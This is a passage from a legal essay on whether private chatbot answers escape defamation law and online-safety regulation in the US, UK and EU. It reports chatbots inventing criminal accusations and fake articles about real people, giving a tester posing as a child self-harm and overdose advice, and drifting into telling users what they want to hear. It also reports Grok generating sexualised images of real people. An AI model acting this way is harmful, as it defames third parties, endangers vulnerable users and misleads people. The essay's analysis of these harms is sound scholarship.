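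The New York University clinic, supporting neither side, argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic* (Musser, Wang and Karr, 2024) that the court should weigh the disclaimers against OpenAI's marketing. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4 for "greater accuracy" and publicised its results on standardised tests. It had also acknowledged that false answers could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because users would come to trust the models. The clinic cited Harcrow v. Struhar (1999), in which a Georgia court held that a defendant had accused the plaintiffs of an "atrocious act" even though he wrote that he was not saying they were responsible.

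Courts have since had more reason to think that some users take these answers as fact. The Uswitch survey, for instance, found people acting on a chatbot's personal advice without checking it elsewhere. An article on Inforrm, a British media law blog, predicts that Cason's assumption about reasonable users will become harder to sustain as people rely on AI more at work and at home. The Munich judges rejected much the same argument when Google made it about AI Overviews.

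Warnings raise a separate problem of fault. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and tells it anyway. He quoted Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth", and took this to show that OpenAI knew it was circulating falsehoods. Cason treated the warnings as evidence of care. Her reading fits the actual-malice test better, because the test concerns the statement at issue, and a company can know that some of its answers are false without knowing that this one is.

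Musser and colleagues would keep the requirement of fault, because it protects free speech, but would look for fault in the company's decisions. They suggest using product liability law to judge how the company designed the system. They would borrow from agency law, which governs responsibility for those who act on someone's behalf, to judge how the company supervised the system after release. A plaintiff would then have to identify something the company did that was unreasonably risky. This seems a better compromise than a rule that depends on a line of small print, though Walters would still have lost, because he presented no such evidence.

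### English law and very small audiences

In English law, as in American law, a statement to one person is a publication. But two rules can stop a claim when the audience is tiny.

The Court of Appeal set the older rule in Jameel v Dow Jones (2005). The Wall Street Journal's website had linked to a list of alleged early donors to al-Qaeda, and Yousef Jameel, a Saudi businessman, sued in London because the list appeared to name him. Dow Jones, the newspaper's publisher, produced evidence that only five subscribers in England had opened the list. Three were Jameel's own lawyers or associates, and the other two did not know him. The court stopped the case as an abuse of process because any damage to Jameel's reputation in England was minimal and a trial would have cost far more than the vindication was worth.

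The court in Jameel also considered Duke of Brunswick v Harmer (1849), in which the duke sent a servant to buy a copy of a 17-year-old newspaper, then successfully sued over that one sale. The court thought such a claim would no longer survive. A man who gets his friends to question a chatbot until it defames him, and then sues over what they read, would face the same objection.

Under the stricter rule in section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is not defamatory unless its publication "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to the claimant's reputation. A body that trades for profit must show serious financial loss. In Lachaux v Independent Print (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that the test depends on the statement's actual effect on the people who received it, as well as on how damaging the words are in themselves.

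According to Inforrm, a claimant in Walters's position would probably struggle to show serious harm in England, because the only reader did not believe the accusation. An English court could therefore rule for OpenAI without deciding whether the reply was a publication or whether the warnings worked. UK Human Rights Blog reported in November 2025 that no UK court had yet given judgment in a defamation case about AI-generated content.

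Neither rule sets a minimum number of readers. In Dhir v Saddler (2017), a High Court judge held that when few people receive a statement, who they are usually matters more than how many there are. If a chatbot falsely tells a hospital that a surgeon has lost her licence, and the hospital withdraws a job offer, one reader could be enough. The drafting-tool defence would protect the provider even then.

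### Many small harms

The English rules are harder to apply when an answer service repeats an accusation to one person at a time. Suppose that it tells 40 homeowners, each asking alone, that a court has fined a small electrical company for dangerous wiring. They all hire someone else, and the company loses £500 of profit each time:

40 × £500 = £20,000

For a small company, £20,000 could be a serious financial loss, but £500 would not be. If a newspaper had printed the accusation, a court would consider its effect on all 40 readers together, because they had read the same statement. The electrical company would first have to persuade the court that 40 separately generated replies amounted to one statement. It would have a reasonable chance if the wording hardly varied. But if one reply mentioned a fine and another a house fire, the provider could argue that each was a different statement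 with a single reader. The provider could then ask the court to stop each claim under Jameel, on the ground that £500 is too little to justify a trial.

The harm may also fall on many different people. If 100,000 false answers each concerned a different person and had one reader, the victims could not combine their losses to meet the serious-harm threshold, since each can sue only over her own reputation. A few might have lost a job and be able to show serious harm, if they learned that a false answer was the reason. Most would have lost something smaller, such as a customer or an invitation, and an English court would probably dismiss their claims even if it accepted that every answer was a publication.

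## The case that private answers escape rules written for shared media

A regulator can act when nobody has lost enough money to sue. It does not have to prove the loss that a false answer caused a particular person, and it can make a provider look for faults before anyone complains. People who think private answers escape accountability are mostly thinking of this kind of regulation, because a service that writes to each user separately may reach as many people as a broadcaster or social network without meeting the legal definition of either.

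### An audience of one

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, makes the broadest version of the argument. Its *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that information is moving towards an "audience of one", in which each person reads material that a machine has tailored to them. This could reinforce people's existing beliefs, including mistaken ones, and make them less likely to agree on basic facts.

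An AI model could come to tell users what they want to hear without anyone planning it. Developers adjust the model to give replies that people like, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. The finished product then stores what each user has said, which makes it easier to predict what that user would like to hear. According to the guidance, these two effects reinforce each other.

The Council ties this to Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information and hold opinions as well as the freedom to speak. Under Article 10, governments must both refrain from censorship and foster open and pluralistic debate. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet ruled on generative AI when the Council's experts wrote the guidance.

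The loss of a shared information space is a prediction, and the guidance mostly presents it as one. It also acknowledges that personalised answers could leave voters better informed. Elsewhere it warns of almost the opposite danger, that AI will make everyone's writing and ideas more alike, and cites an experiment in which AI help improved individual participants' ideas but made the group's ideas 41% less diverse. Both dangers could occur at once. A thousand users might get the same bland account of a tax proposal, with a few sentences adjusted to please each of them. They would still share most of their facts, but none of them could see what the others had read.

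The Council recommends that governments set up independent observatories to test AI systems continuously and publish what they find. It also recommends assessing how these systems affect freedom of expression, with extra assessments during elections. It says users should be able to take their conversation history to a competing service, and regulators should be able to suspend a product until its provider corrects it. For harms to society as a whole, it suggests collective redress. Of these measures, the observatories come closest to replacing the checks that rival newspapers used to make on each other's stories. But an observatory that puts its own questions to a chatbot sees only the answers it gets, which may differ from those other people receive.

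The guidance is now final but not binding. CADE's *The Council of Europe opens public consultation on AI* (2025), from a civil-society project on digital policy, described the recommendations as non-binding when the Council published a draft in July 2025. The Council's media committee adopted the text that December, subject to editorial changes. The version sent to the member states' representatives in March 2026, the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), kept the warning about an audience of one. The representatives "took note" of the guidance, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026). That is weaker than adopting a formal recommendation to governments, which would not have been binding either.

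### Chatbots as digital media

In *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2024), the law professor Gilad Abiri shares the Council's worry about fragmentation but puts more weight on how chatbots continue a development that, he argues, began with search engines and social networks. All three depend on algorithms and huge amounts of personal data, and a handful of companies control them. They also let information bypass the local editors and institutions that used to decide what was published.

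If chatbots are media, preventing measurable harms such as discrimination or security breaches is not enough. Abiri wants media institutions that people trust and have good reason to trust, and he sees two obstacles. AI companies make money from attention and personal data, a business model that does not always reward accuracy. They are also global businesses with few ties to the communities they inform.

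He argues that the EU's AI Act would not remove these obstacles even if it put chatbots in its high-risk category, which he considers very unlikely. Providers would have to check their training data for gaps and bias, but they could exploit users' data as before. The cost of compliance might even make advertising more attractive to them.

Abiri takes his own remedies from a decade of proposals about social media and doesn't favour any one of them. Legislators could protect companies from liability only if they behave reasonably, or could strengthen competition in the industry. Local newspapers, universities and charities could help write the rules on acceptable content and flag replies that break them. He also adopts the legal scholar Jack Balkin's idea of information fiduciaries, under which a company that gathers personal information in a relationship of trust would owe its users care,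 confidentiality and loyalty, much as a doctor or lawyer does.

Some of these remedies are harder to apply to private answers than Abiri acknowledges. An anti-racism charity can read and flag a post on a social network, but it can flag a chatbot's private reply only if the user or the provider passes it on. Fiduciary duties fit better because they already apply to doctors and lawyers, who advise people one at a time.

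### What the Online Safety Act left out

The UK's Online Safety Act shows how a private answer can fall outside a statute's wording. The act became law in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT came out, but Rei-Anderson observes in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026) that it mostly reflects older concerns. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists the types of service the act covers. User-to-user services, such as social networks, let people share messages, images or other material with one another. Search services let people search more than one website or database. Services that publish pornography must use effective age checks to keep children out.

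A standalone chatbot that answers only from what its model learned in training may do none of these things. Most private chatbot conversations fall outside the definition of a user-to-user service. Section 55 of the act defines user-generated content as content that another user may encounter by means of the service, and nobody else encounters a reply in a one-to-one chat.

In a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Viscount Colville gave Replika as an example. Replika creates an AI companion for each user, who cannot share it with anyone else. Colville said 2% of children aged nine to 17 had used it. The minister, Lord Hanson, replied that the act already covered many chatbots because they searched live websites or let users share content. When Colville pressed him about Replika, Hanson promised to consider the point.

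ChatGPT and most of its main rivals search the web, so the act covers them at least in part, but its duties may not apply to what they write. A search service has to deal with illegal material in its search results, which the act defines as content presented in response to a user's search request. Rei-Anderson doubts that this includes pages a chatbot looks up for the user, let alone the text it composes from them. In *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, the law firm Taylor Wessing raises a similar doubt about chatbots that a social network runs itself.

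Ofcom has sometimes read the act more broadly. Some websites let users design a chatbot that other people can talk to. According to Rei-Anderson, Ofcom classed everything such a chatbot writes as user-generated content in a November 2024 letter. Rei-Anderson finds this questionable because each reply may go to only one person. The section 55 definition seems to support that objection, since many people can use the same chatbot without being able to read one another's conversations.

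The doubt matters because a conversation can be dangerous even if nobody else sees it. Colville described an Online Safety Act Network test in which a tester posed as a 13-year-old on ChatGPT. Within two minutes the chatbot gave advice on cutting oneself safely, and within 40 minutes it had listed pills for an overdose. A real child's parents might never have seen the conversation.

### Grok on X and Grok alone

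Rules for shared media can cover some of a chatbot's output and not the rest, as the case of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows. In January 2026, people were using Grok's account on the social network X to create sexualised images of real people, including images of children. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X is a user-to-user service, and other users could see the images that Grok posted there.

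People could also use Grok by itself. A man could ask it for a sexual image of a colleague and keep the result on his phone. Ofcom decided that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service, as Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* records. According to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, this was because xAI's own service had no user-to-user or search element.

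Rei-Anderson adds that the pornography rules did apply to xAI, since Grok could generate such material. But those rules mainly require age checks, which may stop a child from seeing the image of the colleague but don't protect the colleague.

Treating the two cases differently makes some sense, but only for harms that grow with the audience. An image on X can reach millions of people in a day, while one on a phone may never leave it. If the man later posts his image on a social network, the act applies to that network. Other harms don't need a large audience. Making an indecent image of a child is a crime in the UK even if nobody shares it, and encouragement to commit suicide can kill the only person who reads it.

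The usual safeguards also depend on other people seeing the material. In its 2024 letter, Ofcom reminded services in scope that users must have an easy way to report illegal posts. The colleague or one of her friends could report the picture if it were on X, but in a private chat only the man who asked for it can report it.

Even on X, enforcement has been slow. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* shows that the case was still open in August 2026. By then Ofcom had set aside several of the duties concerning children without deciding whether X had broken them.

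### Closing the gap

Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained for the government, in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, that the UK's Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI. The act left out services that answered only from their underlying model and had no way to share content. The government announced on 16 February 2026 that it would bring chatbot providers under the act's illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). It did so by adding a power to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was then before Parliament.

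Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that the amendment would let ministers change any provision of the act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. The law firm Wiggin notes that the bill also made it a criminal offence to make or supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content.

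The power to write regulations did not itself bring any chatbot under the act, so a standalone chatbot like Replika stays outside it until regulations take effect. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. The consultation covers which services should fall under the act and what their providers should have to do, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The proposals extend to image, video and audio generators and to tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) also lists coding tools.

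The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport accepts much of the argument about private answers. It says chatbots "talk to one person, in private, often for hours at a time", which makes harm harder for parents and regulators to find. Providers covered by the act would have to assess how their service might generate illegal material and reduce that risk. If they failed, Ofcom could fine them £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was larger.

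Rei-Anderson doubts that adding chatbots to the list of services will be enough, because the act is built around limiting the spread of illegal content. A social network assessing its risks must consider how easily, quickly and widely material may spread through its service. A reply to one user does not spread, so even a dangerous chatbot looks safe by that measure. The act also requires services to consider their algorithms, a word it uses 22 times but never defines. Rei-Anderson thinks the context points to the software that decides which posts people see, a meaning that may not cover language models.

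The government could answer this objection, because it has the power to rewrite the provisions as well as the list. Its announcement already refers to the risk that a service produces illegal content, and a test based on that risk would suit a chatbot better than one based on how widely content spreads. Rei-Anderson's other worry is harder to deal with. A provider might read users' conversations to show that it was meeting its duties, and people tell chatbots things they would not post on a social network. Testing the system before release would intrude less, but it would miss failures that appear only after hours of conversation with a particular person.

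### Errors and persuasion that break no law

Even a complete fix would cover only a small part of what can go wrong in a private answer. The new power concerns illegal AI-generated content, as Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains. Under the Online Safety Act, illegal content means material that amounts to a criminal offence. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, lists terrorism, child sexual abuse and the sale of drugs or weapons among the areas where services must take proactive measures.

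Mark Walters could sue in England over ChatGPT's false story about him, but Ofcom would have no illegal content to act on, because defamation there is a civil wrong rather than a crime. The act did create an offence of sending a false message, but it applies only to someone who knows the message is false and intends it to cause harm, so it would not cover a company whose chatbot makes a mistake.

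A wrong polling date or drug dose is normally lawful too, and so is a one-sided answer about immigration. The duties in the consultation would not apply even if a chatbot gave that answer to five million people before an election. UK broadcasters have duties of impartiality, but the Online Safety Act has no equivalent for chatbots.

Parliament stopped at illegal content after a dispute over lawful speech. An earlier version of the bill would have made the largest services deal with some lawful material that could harm adults, but the government dropped that part in 2022 after critics objected that companies would delete legitimate speech. The objection applies to private answers too, perhaps more strongly, because a regulator that judged lawful replies would be supervising what people may read when they are alone.

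Woodhouse explains that services in scope must also keep children away from some lawful material, such as posts that promote eating disorders. But the new power does not cover lawful content. A standalone chatbot that encouraged a 13-year-old to starve herself might therefore fall under the act without breaking any of its new duties, unless the government used a different power.

### The Digital Services Act and the public

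The EU's Digital Services Act applies its duties for online platforms to services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. The act defines dissemination to the public as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people, at the request of the user who supplied it. This covers a post on a social network but not an email to three friends.

A private answer does not meet the definition because it goes to one person and because its text comes from the provider's own system instead of from another user. Abiri therefore concedes that the act probably does not cover generative AI, though he thinks it would be a better model than the AI Act. The act bases its heaviest duties on a service's size, which he regards as a fair guide to its influence on society. It also requires transparency about the algorithms that select what people see.

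A company whose answers count as its own statements avoids a platform's duties, but if it is sued, it also loses a platform's defence, as Google did in Munich.

The act defines search engines separately, and that definition does not depend on dissemination to the public. It covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites and that return results "in any format". Google Search has been on the EU's list of very large search engines since 2023, so it was already subject to the act's strictest duties when AI Overviews appeared in it.

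ChatGPT is harder to classify because it searches the web for some questions and answers others from its model alone. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, above the 45 million threshold for a very large search engine. In late 2025 the European Commission was assessing whether to add ChatGPT to the list of designated services. Even if a designation covered the search feature, lawyers could dispute whether it also covered replies written without a search.

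For services on the list, the EU's rules go further than the UK's. Very large search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, even when the material is lawful. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission could therefore ask Google whether its AI Overviews mislead voters, which Ofcom could not do under the illegal content duties. But the company makes the first assessment itself, and the duty concerns risks across the whole service, so it does little for a person who got one bad answer.

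### Where private advice carries more duties

In some fields the law is stricter about private advice than about publication, which counts against the view that regulation depends on an audience. The US Supreme Court had to distinguish the two in Lowe v. SEC (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after he was convicted of several offences, including taking a client's money. He then published newsletters recommending which shares to buy and sell, and the SEC asked the courts to stop him.

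Lowe won. A 1940 law required investment advisers to register but exempted genuine financial publications of general and regular circulation. The Court held that Lowe's newsletters, which gave thousands of subscribers the same recommendations, qualified for the exemption as long as they remained "entirely impersonal". The registration requirement was meant for advisers who deal with clients person to person, in a relationship of trust.

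Three justices reached the same result by relying on the constitutional guarantee of free speech. In their view, the government may require a licence from a professional who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgement based on that client's needs, but not from someone who merely publishes opinions for anyone to read.

Similarly, a doctor who carelessly tells a patient to take the wrong dose can face a malpractice claim, but the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons was not liable to its readers. A patient reasonably assumes that the doctor has considered her age, her weight and the other drugs she takes, while a reader of a general book knows that its author has never met her.

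By this reasoning, the more an answer service tailors its answers, the closer it moves to heavier regulation. A chatbot that explains what a bond is resembles Lowe's newsletter. If a 62-year-old describes her savings, pension and mortgage, and the chatbot tells her which fund to buy, the exchange looks much more like a consultation. The provider would reply that it never agreed to act as her adviser and that it warned her to check the answer. Lowe does not settle that dispute, because the Court was interpreting one statute and the case involved a human publisher.

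Financial regulation also shows that officials can supervise advice the public never sees. Registered advisers in the United States must keep copies of their written recommendations to clients, and the regulator can inspect them. An inspector reading those files can discover that an adviser has been recommending the same unsuitable fund to dozens of people, none of whom knows about the others. Balkin's proposal for information fiduciaries would borrow the adviser's duty of loyalty, but that duty is hard to enforce without such records.

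The comparison with professional advisers does not apply to every private answer. Professional duties exist in particular fields, such as investment, medicine and law, and most people who discuss politics are not licensed to do so. Advisers also owe their duties mainly to the client. Those duties would protect the woman with the pension from a bad recommendation, but would do little for a fund manager whom the chatbot falsely described to her as a fraudster.

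## The case for relying on competition and user choice

New rules may be unnecessary if companies already lose users when their chatbots give poor answers. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) sets out this argument in detail. Zhang, a legal researcher at the Technical University of Munich, wants policymakers to ask whether competition can reduce a risk before they regulate what chatbots tell people.

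### How competition could correct answers

Zhang thinks competition can handle bias, misinformation, and harmful content such as hate speech. Zhang would regulate the disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement, because some users may welcome a look into a stranger's private life or a free copy of a newspaper article, and they won't leave a service that provides it.

Some of the pressure on AI companies comes from rival chatbots. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's answers can switch to Gemini or Claude within seconds, without leaving friends behind as they might when quitting a social network. Zhang argues that the largest company won't pull away from its rivals by collecting the most user data, because language models learn mostly from publicly available text and extra users bring only a small advantage. Two or three strong rivals may be enough to keep up the pressure. The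 US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reasoned in 2018 that internet providers face sufficient pressure where only two of them compete.

In early 2024 Zhang counted more than ten competitors to ChatGPT. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on different models' answers, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4 that March, and a Google model was in the lead by November. Switching has probably become harder since, because a service that stores information about a user's diet and job has an advantage over one she has never tried.

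Chatbots also compete with newspapers, search engines and other sources. Zhang cites research that found unreliable websites gained visitors during the Covid-19 pandemic, but most people still relied on established outlets. In another study, participants were more likely to judge a news headline inaccurate if AI had written it. Zhang takes this as a sign that readers are critical, but it looks more like general distrust than skill at spotting errors, because the participants also doubted AI headlines that were true.

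Competition can work even if some users aren't careful. If enough critical users leave a service when its answers get worse, the company has a reason to improve them for everybody.

### Which rules would go and which would stay

Zhang rejects four kinds of regulation. Zhang argues that bans on categories of content would make companies overcautious and turn ChatGPT into a "SorryGPT" that apologises instead of answering. Licensing would keep start-ups out of the market, and compulsory filtering of training data would burden the whole industry. Zhang opposes any legal duty to respond to complaints about answers, partly because people disagree about what counts as a bad answer.

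Companies would still have to disclose where their training data came from, how well their models perform and what they do about known risks. They would have to make AI-generated images and audio detectable, though not text, which Zhang thinks people can check more easily. Auditors would check whether companies had followed the disclosure rules, but not whether their models' answers were true. Zhang also supports measures against market concentration.

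Courts could still hold a company liable, but a plaintiff would have to show real harm and not just a risk of it. The court would then apply the Hand formula, named after an American judge. Under it, a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Zhang prefers a version that compares the cost of each additional precaution with its additional benefit.

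### Usefulness, freedom and past mistakes

Regulation could also take away personalization that users value. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to draft a contract, for example, wants her own firm's clauses and layout. *The Trust Constraint on Personalized AI*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that a model without this kind of context has limited use. Context can also make answers safer. If it shows that a user is a nurse, a system may be better able to tell a professional question about overdoses from a dangerous one.

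ICLE expects competition and user feedback to correct many cases of bias, because professional users quickly notice distorted output. That is plausible for a lawyer, who knows what a good contract looks like, but less so for someone who asks about a tax proposal because she knows nothing about it.

Another argument rests on the right to receive information. Zhang points out that the US guarantee of free speech protects listeners as well as speakers. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court reasoned that people might be afraid to tell the government what they wanted to read. Chatbot users might likewise be afraid to ask questions if officials could inspect them. The argument has less force against a duty to correct a false accusation after a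 complaint, since a regulator would not need to know who had asked the question.

Zhang also argues that regulators of new media have repeatedly overreached. When radio was new, people feared that it would distort public opinion. The FCC later adopted the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to air opposing views. Critics accused officials of abusing the doctrine, and the FCC dropped it in 1987. In 1985 a court struck down rules that made cable companies carry local television stations. In 2018 the FCC abandoned most of its network neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic.

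This history is less one-sided than Zhang suggests. In 1997, the Supreme Court upheld a later law requiring cable systems to carry local stations. The FCC voted to restore network neutrality in April 2024, months before Zhang's article came out. A federal appeals court blocked the rules the following January because it found that the FCC lacked the legal power to make them, not because competition had made them unnecessary.

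Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

### What users notice

If a chatbot leaves the baking powder out of a cake recipe, the cake won't rise. The user may blame herself the first time, but after a few flat cakes she will probably look for recipes elsewhere. The error harms her directly, and she can see it and punish the company for it.

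Other errors stay hidden unless the user looks for them. A woman who asks whether she can claim a tax deduction may accept a wrong "no" and overpay for years. Competition helps her only if she opens the sources or asks elsewhere. Zhang acknowledges that researchers still need to find out whether users are critical enough, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many are not.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses a month of web browsing by 900 people in the United States. They clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Pew Research Center, which published the data from March 2025, found that 88% of the AI Overviews cited at least three sources. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was an AI Overview and 15% when there was not. They ended their browsing session after 26%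 of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. AI Overviews may not have caused all of these differences, since Google may show them for questions that need less reading.

People check chatbots' sources somewhat more often, at least when they know that researchers are studying them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but still clicked on only about 12% of them and hovered over about 22%. Users were mostly satisfied even with services whose references were less accurate. This is a problem for Zhang's argument, because a company competing for satisfied users gains little from better references if users don't notice them.

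Users can judge a chatbot's answer better by opening its links than by counting them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash gave 4.0 links per reply and GPT-4o-mini gave 1.3, but it found that how often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy.

Surveys suggest that people click through to sources more often than the browsing study found. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links. Press Gazette puts the figure at 42% among people who use chatbots for news, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The survey questions don't match what the browsing study measured, but people probably also overstate how careful they are. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives Zhang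 some support, finding that people who click through from a chatbot are more likely than search or social media users to be verifying something. A third of those who use chatbots for news also ask them whether a source is reliable, though this means trusting the chatbot again.

People may check AI answers less as they get used to them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, describes a UK survey by Ipsos for a publishers' association. About a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode once a month stopped at its answer, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves concludes that regular use makes people complacent, but people who rarely check may be more likely to become daily users. The publishers also have a commercial interest in getting people to click through to their sites.

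### An experiment on checking

The best evidence on when people check a chatbot's answers comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. One wrong answer named a mosquito species as the individual man-eating animal that had killed the most people, when the correct answer was a tigress. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button to search the web or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

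Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI services for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, and the more they trusted chatbots, the less they checked. Zhang could reasonably point to the 82 as the critical users a market needs, but the study probably encouraged checking by paying people to answer questions and showing them a search button.

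Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted a second AI service did better overall, but found no reliable benefit when the first chatbot was wrong. The second service seems to have helped mainly by convincing people to accept answers that were already right. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict accuracy.

In one study, half the participants used a chatbot that included emojis and friendly phrases, and they agreed with wrong answers more often than participants who used a neutral chatbot. If users prefer friendly chatbots, competition could reward companies for a style that makes errors harder to notice.

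### Using several services

Zhang is right that many people use more than one service. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users had an average of 2.83 chatbots each, and only 17.6% relied on one. In a survey for *LLMartini* (2025), 93% of 383 mostly young respondents used at least two. Neither group represents the public, but national figures also suggest that using several is common. According to Gottfried and colleagues, about half of US adults use chatbots, 44% use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, so at least roughly a fifth of all adults must use both.

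But people who use two services may not compare their answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* suggests that people choose different chatbots for different tasks. Someone who writes code with one and plans holidays with another may never see two answers to the same question.

Even users who do compare may not protect anyone else. A shopper who returns a faulty toaster helps other customers because the manufacturer sold them the same model, but private AI answers vary from user to user. Suppose one reader in 100 checks an answer and finds the mistake. If the service repeats the mistake to 1,000 people, about ten will notice, and some may complain or leave, but a mistake that appears in only one answer has a 99% chance of going unnoticed. Competition can therefore push companies to fix common errors and improve average quality, but rare errors may persist for a long time.

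### Harm to someone who is not a customer

The argument is weakest when an error harms someone other than the user. Suppose a father asks a chatbot about two childminders, and it falsely tells him that one has a conviction for assault. He hires the other, who looks after his children well, and he is grateful for the warning. The first childminder loses the work, but she may never have used the chatbot, so she can't respond by switching to a competitor.

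The father may even prefer a chatbot that makes this kind of mistake. A missed conviction could put his children in danger, whereas a false accusation only leads him to turn away someone he can easily replace. A company that wanted to please him would be more careful to avoid missing convictions than inventing them.

Zhang discusses a similar case, in which ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Zhang doubts that this harmed the professor, because sceptics could easily check the claim and most people would treat the answer like "a fool wielding a bullhorn". But a man with a bullhorn has an audience, and someone in it may know that he is wrong, whereas the father reads the answer alone and has no particular reason to doubt it.

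Zhang also argues that a false answer does no substantial social harm unless the user spreads it. But the father harms the childminder without telling anyone. Zhang's own reasoning about privacy also applies here, because users will not punish a company for something that hurts only other people.

Some users have a reason to check an AI's answers. Riehl was a journalist who could have embarrassed himself by publishing the story about Walters, and an employer with only one good applicant would not want to lose her over a mistake. Bad publicity can also protect outsiders. The Washington Post itself reported the accusation against the professor, and AI companies want to avoid that kind of coverage. But newspapers can report only the errors that somebody discovers, and even then a complaint may not be enough, as the publishers in Munich found.

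For this reason, Zhang seems wrong to oppose a duty to respond to complaints from people whom an answer describes. People may disagree about whether an answer is biased, but court records can show whether the childminder has a conviction. Zhang notes that companies already let users give feedback voluntarily, but the childminder is not the user who received the answer.

Liability could in principle make the company take her loss into account. Suppose that an additional check would cost a provider £2 million a year and prevent 100 false accusations, each of which would cause a loss of £30,000:

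100 × £30,000 = £3,000,000

Under the Hand formula, the provider would be negligent if it left out the check. But if only two of the 100 victims found out and sued successfully, it would pay far less in damages:

2 × £30,000 = £60,000

Unless punitive damages or bad publicity made up the difference, leaving out the check would be cheaper.

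## Can a defamed person find out and prove what strangers were told?

A person can sue over a false answer only after she learns of it, and she then has to prove that somebody else read it. Two American cases against Google show how plaintiffs have tried to do this. In each, a judge has refused to throw the case out, but judges at that stage assume the plaintiff's account is true. No court has yet found any of the allegations to be true.

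### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a conservative activist and filmmaker in Tennessee. According to his complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X the same day, and a Google employee who had tested Bard offered to help. Two months later she wrote that her efforts had failed and that she had resigned. Starbuck's lawyers sent Google formal letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and he sued in Delaware that October.

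The lawsuit concerns 22 answers that Google's AI products gave between 14 August and 17 October, after those letters. The judge's opinion of 24 July 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), lists them all. One answer said that at least eight women had accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, and another that he was accused of raping a minor. Four linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when he says he was in Tennessee. The last said that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck alleges that the AI also made up news articles to support its claims. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

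Starbuck knows much less about who read the statements. His complaint rarely makes clear who typed the questions, though it mentions an unnamed third party who asked some of them on 15 August. If he typed a question himself and nobody else saw the reply, there was no publication. Google told the court that he had deliberately misused its tools to get the statements, and that his lawsuit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

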